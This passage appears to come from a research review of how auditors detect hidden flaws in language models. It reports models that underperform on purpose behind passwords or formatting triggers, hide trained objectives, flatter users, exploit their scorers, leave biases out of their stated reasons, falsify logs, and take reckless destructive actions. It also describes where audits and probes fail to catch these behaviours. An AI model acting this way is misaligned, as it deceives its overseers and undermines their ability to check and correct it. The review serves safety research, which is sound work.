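False alarms were the main weakness. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of these described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. When a model did have a planted flaw, the auditor usually listed it first, which would help a person sort through the reports.

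The conditions favoured input testing. A script written to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24, and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra had named the same three kinds. The underestimated groups contained 6% to 13% of patients, so none was a rare trigger. An auditor can also cover 25 numerical inputs far more thoroughly than the text a person might type into a chatbot.

### An unstated bias in loan decisions

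Input tests can also show that a commercial language model's stated reason is false. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for influences that seven models left out of their reasoning when approving loans, screening job applicants and deciding university admissions.

1. Show an AI model 30 sample applications and ask which attributes might affect the decision. It does not see the tested model's answers, so it cannot simply repeat that model's explanations.
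2. For each attribute, write two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it.
3. Count the pairs in which only the first version succeeds and the pairs in which only the second does. If the attribute has no effect, the two counts should be about equal.
4. Read the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. Discard the attribute if more than 30% of those responses cite it as a reason.

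Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. In one pair that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model rejected one applicant on the grounds of their debt-to-income ratio and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

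Across 2,500 applications, a difference of 3.7 points means that about 92 more pairs favoured the minority applicant than the majority one. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 pairs changed in total, so around 130 favoured the majority applicant. Many reversals may therefore be due to ordinary prompt sensitivity, and a refused applicant could not tell from one changed verdict that religion was the cause. The imbalance over thousands of pairs is still good evidence that religion influenced the decisions.

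Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing another model to favour certain attributes, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. They adjusted their statistical test for the number of attributes, which keeps the chance of any false positive in a run at about 5% if the edits are clean.

Some edits change more than the attribute being tested. An AI judge removed 42% of the candidate attributes for this reason, and some faulty ones probably remained. One application paired the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, which is possible but unusual enough to affect the result by itself. The method also tests only the attributes that the first AI model generates. A finding shows that the explanation omitted an influence, which is part of what a false reason requires, but it gives no evidence that the model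 was trying to hide that influence.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known audit for a hidden objective in 2025. They trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its answers, then trained it further to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found it. The fourth team was the only one without access to the weights or the training data. This is some evidence that greater access helps, but only one team lacked it, and the training data may have helped the other teams more than the weights did. The audit included no models without a hidden objective, so its results can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

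Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others criticise proposals to regulate AI. Further training made the models less likely to confess to their behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each investigation had a limited budget.

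With an ordinary chat interface, the auditor identified 35.5% of the hidden behaviours. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Sheshadri and colleagues class this method as black-box because it needs no activations, but a user of an ordinary chat window could not use it.

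White-box tools had mixed results. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. In one case, autoencoder features about government regulation led the auditor to question a model on AI policy, and the auditor found the model's bias in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1. With either of two black-box tools, it found the same bias in 15 of 16.

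A tool can also produce misleading evidence. Altering the activations to make models more honest caused some of them to admit to misconduct they had not committed. The auditor followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

The success rates are generous because the auditor made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the figures do not show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also gives reason for caution about the documented behaviours used to score the guesses. It screened 13 models from the collection, and only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour when given suitable prompts. The paper's own method, which fine-tunes a limited part of a model, worked on all seven, but those models were chosen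 because they showed the behaviour strongly.

### Audits for deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared five models, some of which performed normally, and another team had to identify the ones that were underperforming. One model, Cedar, was built on a 70-billion-parameter model but imitated an 8-billion-parameter one unless a password appeared before the prompt. Another, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation.

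The auditors spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, classifiers that looked for signs of dishonesty in the activations. In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table gives their estimate of the chance that each model was underperforming. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a guilty model or at most 50% for an innocent one.

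| Model | What it really did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes changed language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent copy of a small model with idle layers added | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. They accused all three innocent models at first and still accused two of them at the end. After the first phase, they named Cedar as the only model fit for release. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the auditors may have exaggerated their estimates. The exact rates mean little in any case, because the sample was only five models and one team of auditors.

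Cedar imitated the weaker model well enough that the auditors found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also responded to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

Training worked better. When Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct solution, its scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had been underperforming. The same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points on the hacking exercises, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. Baobab, which had not been underperforming, also gained 10 points on difficult science questions. One-example training is therefore better at removing underperformance than at proving that it existed.

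Developers also look for underperformance that nobody has planted. *Sandbagging*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. Such grading could catch a model that makes implausible mistakes or discusses holding back, but it would probably miss one that imitated a weaker model as well as Cedar did.

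### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy for white-box tools to detect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour often leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out when it appears in the activations.

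Karvonen and colleagues collected natural examples by sampling 30 answers to each of many thousands of prompts. An AI investigator picked out unexpected behaviours and edited the prompt for each in 5 to 15 ways. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Changing the input was enough to show that the names had caused the mistake.

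They used these results to test three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour, and none of the tools made its predictions more accurate. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's outputs explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

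The test excluded activation patching and every other intervention, because these would come close to running the experiment that Opus had to predict. It also covers only questions that can already be answered by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the tools matter most for questions that no prompt edit can cleanly answer, such as whether a model's unspoken awareness of being tested drove its behaviour.

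System cards include evidence from both input tests and interpretability analyses. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes an outside audit that varied how firmly the prompt stated the model's goal. In a test about falsifying logs, GPT-5 deceived in 3.4% of runs when the prompt gave it a goal, and in 21% when the prompt added that nothing else mattered. This shows that the wording affected the rate of deception, but doesn't show how. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Input tests could not directly support this claim about awareness, but there is also no known correct answer to check it against.

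System-card audits have no answer key, so their success and false-alarm rates are unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, cites an external test in which Apollo Research found GPT-6 Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17% of cases. At that rate, an auditor would need about 1,760 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

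### Five questions and three kinds of method

The table returns to the five alignment questions. Input testing includes reading the model's written reasoning, and attribution includes gradients and relevance patching.

| Question | Input testing | Attribution | Features and circuits | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this answer depend on? | Can show which changes reverse the answer. Cannot show the steps in between. | Can rank the inputs from few examples. Cannot always show which way a change would push the answer. | Can locate the dependence inside the network by patching. Cannot show it by listing active features. | Paired applications in Arcuschin and colleagues; gradients in Zhong and colleagues when examples are few |
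| Does behaviour change with context? | Can measure the effect of cues the tester varies. Cannot rule out cues nobody thought of. | Can score the cues in one prompt. Cannot show what happens in a context nobody ran. | Can suppress a representation of being tested. Cannot guarantee that none of it remains. | Anthropic's suppression experiment on Mythos Preview, and the benchmark line that reduced cheating in Fable 5.2 |
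| Is the stated reason the real one? | Can show that an explanation omits an influence. Cannot show that it is complete. | Can point to inputs the explanation leaves out. Cannot show why it leaves them out. | Can reveal a computation that differs from the stated one. Cannot yet do so for most prompts. | The loan decisions in Arcuschin and colleagues for omissions; the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the computation |
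| Is there harmful behaviour that no test has shown? | Can prove that a failure exists by finding one. Cannot prove that none does. | Can guide a search towards bad inputs. Cannot score a trigger that is missing from the prompt. | Can expose signs of planted behaviour. Cannot certify that a model has none. | Planted behaviours in Sheshadri and colleagues, where black-box tools did best, and backdoor detectors that use activations |
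| Will tested behaviour persist in new conditions? | Can test any condition the auditor can imitate. Cannot speak for the others. | Can describe responses near the tested inputs. Cannot be trusted far from them. | Can predict new cases if the mechanism is right and still in use. Cannot be assumed to hold after retraining. | Weak for every method; the addition feature that also dated journal articles is one encouraging case |
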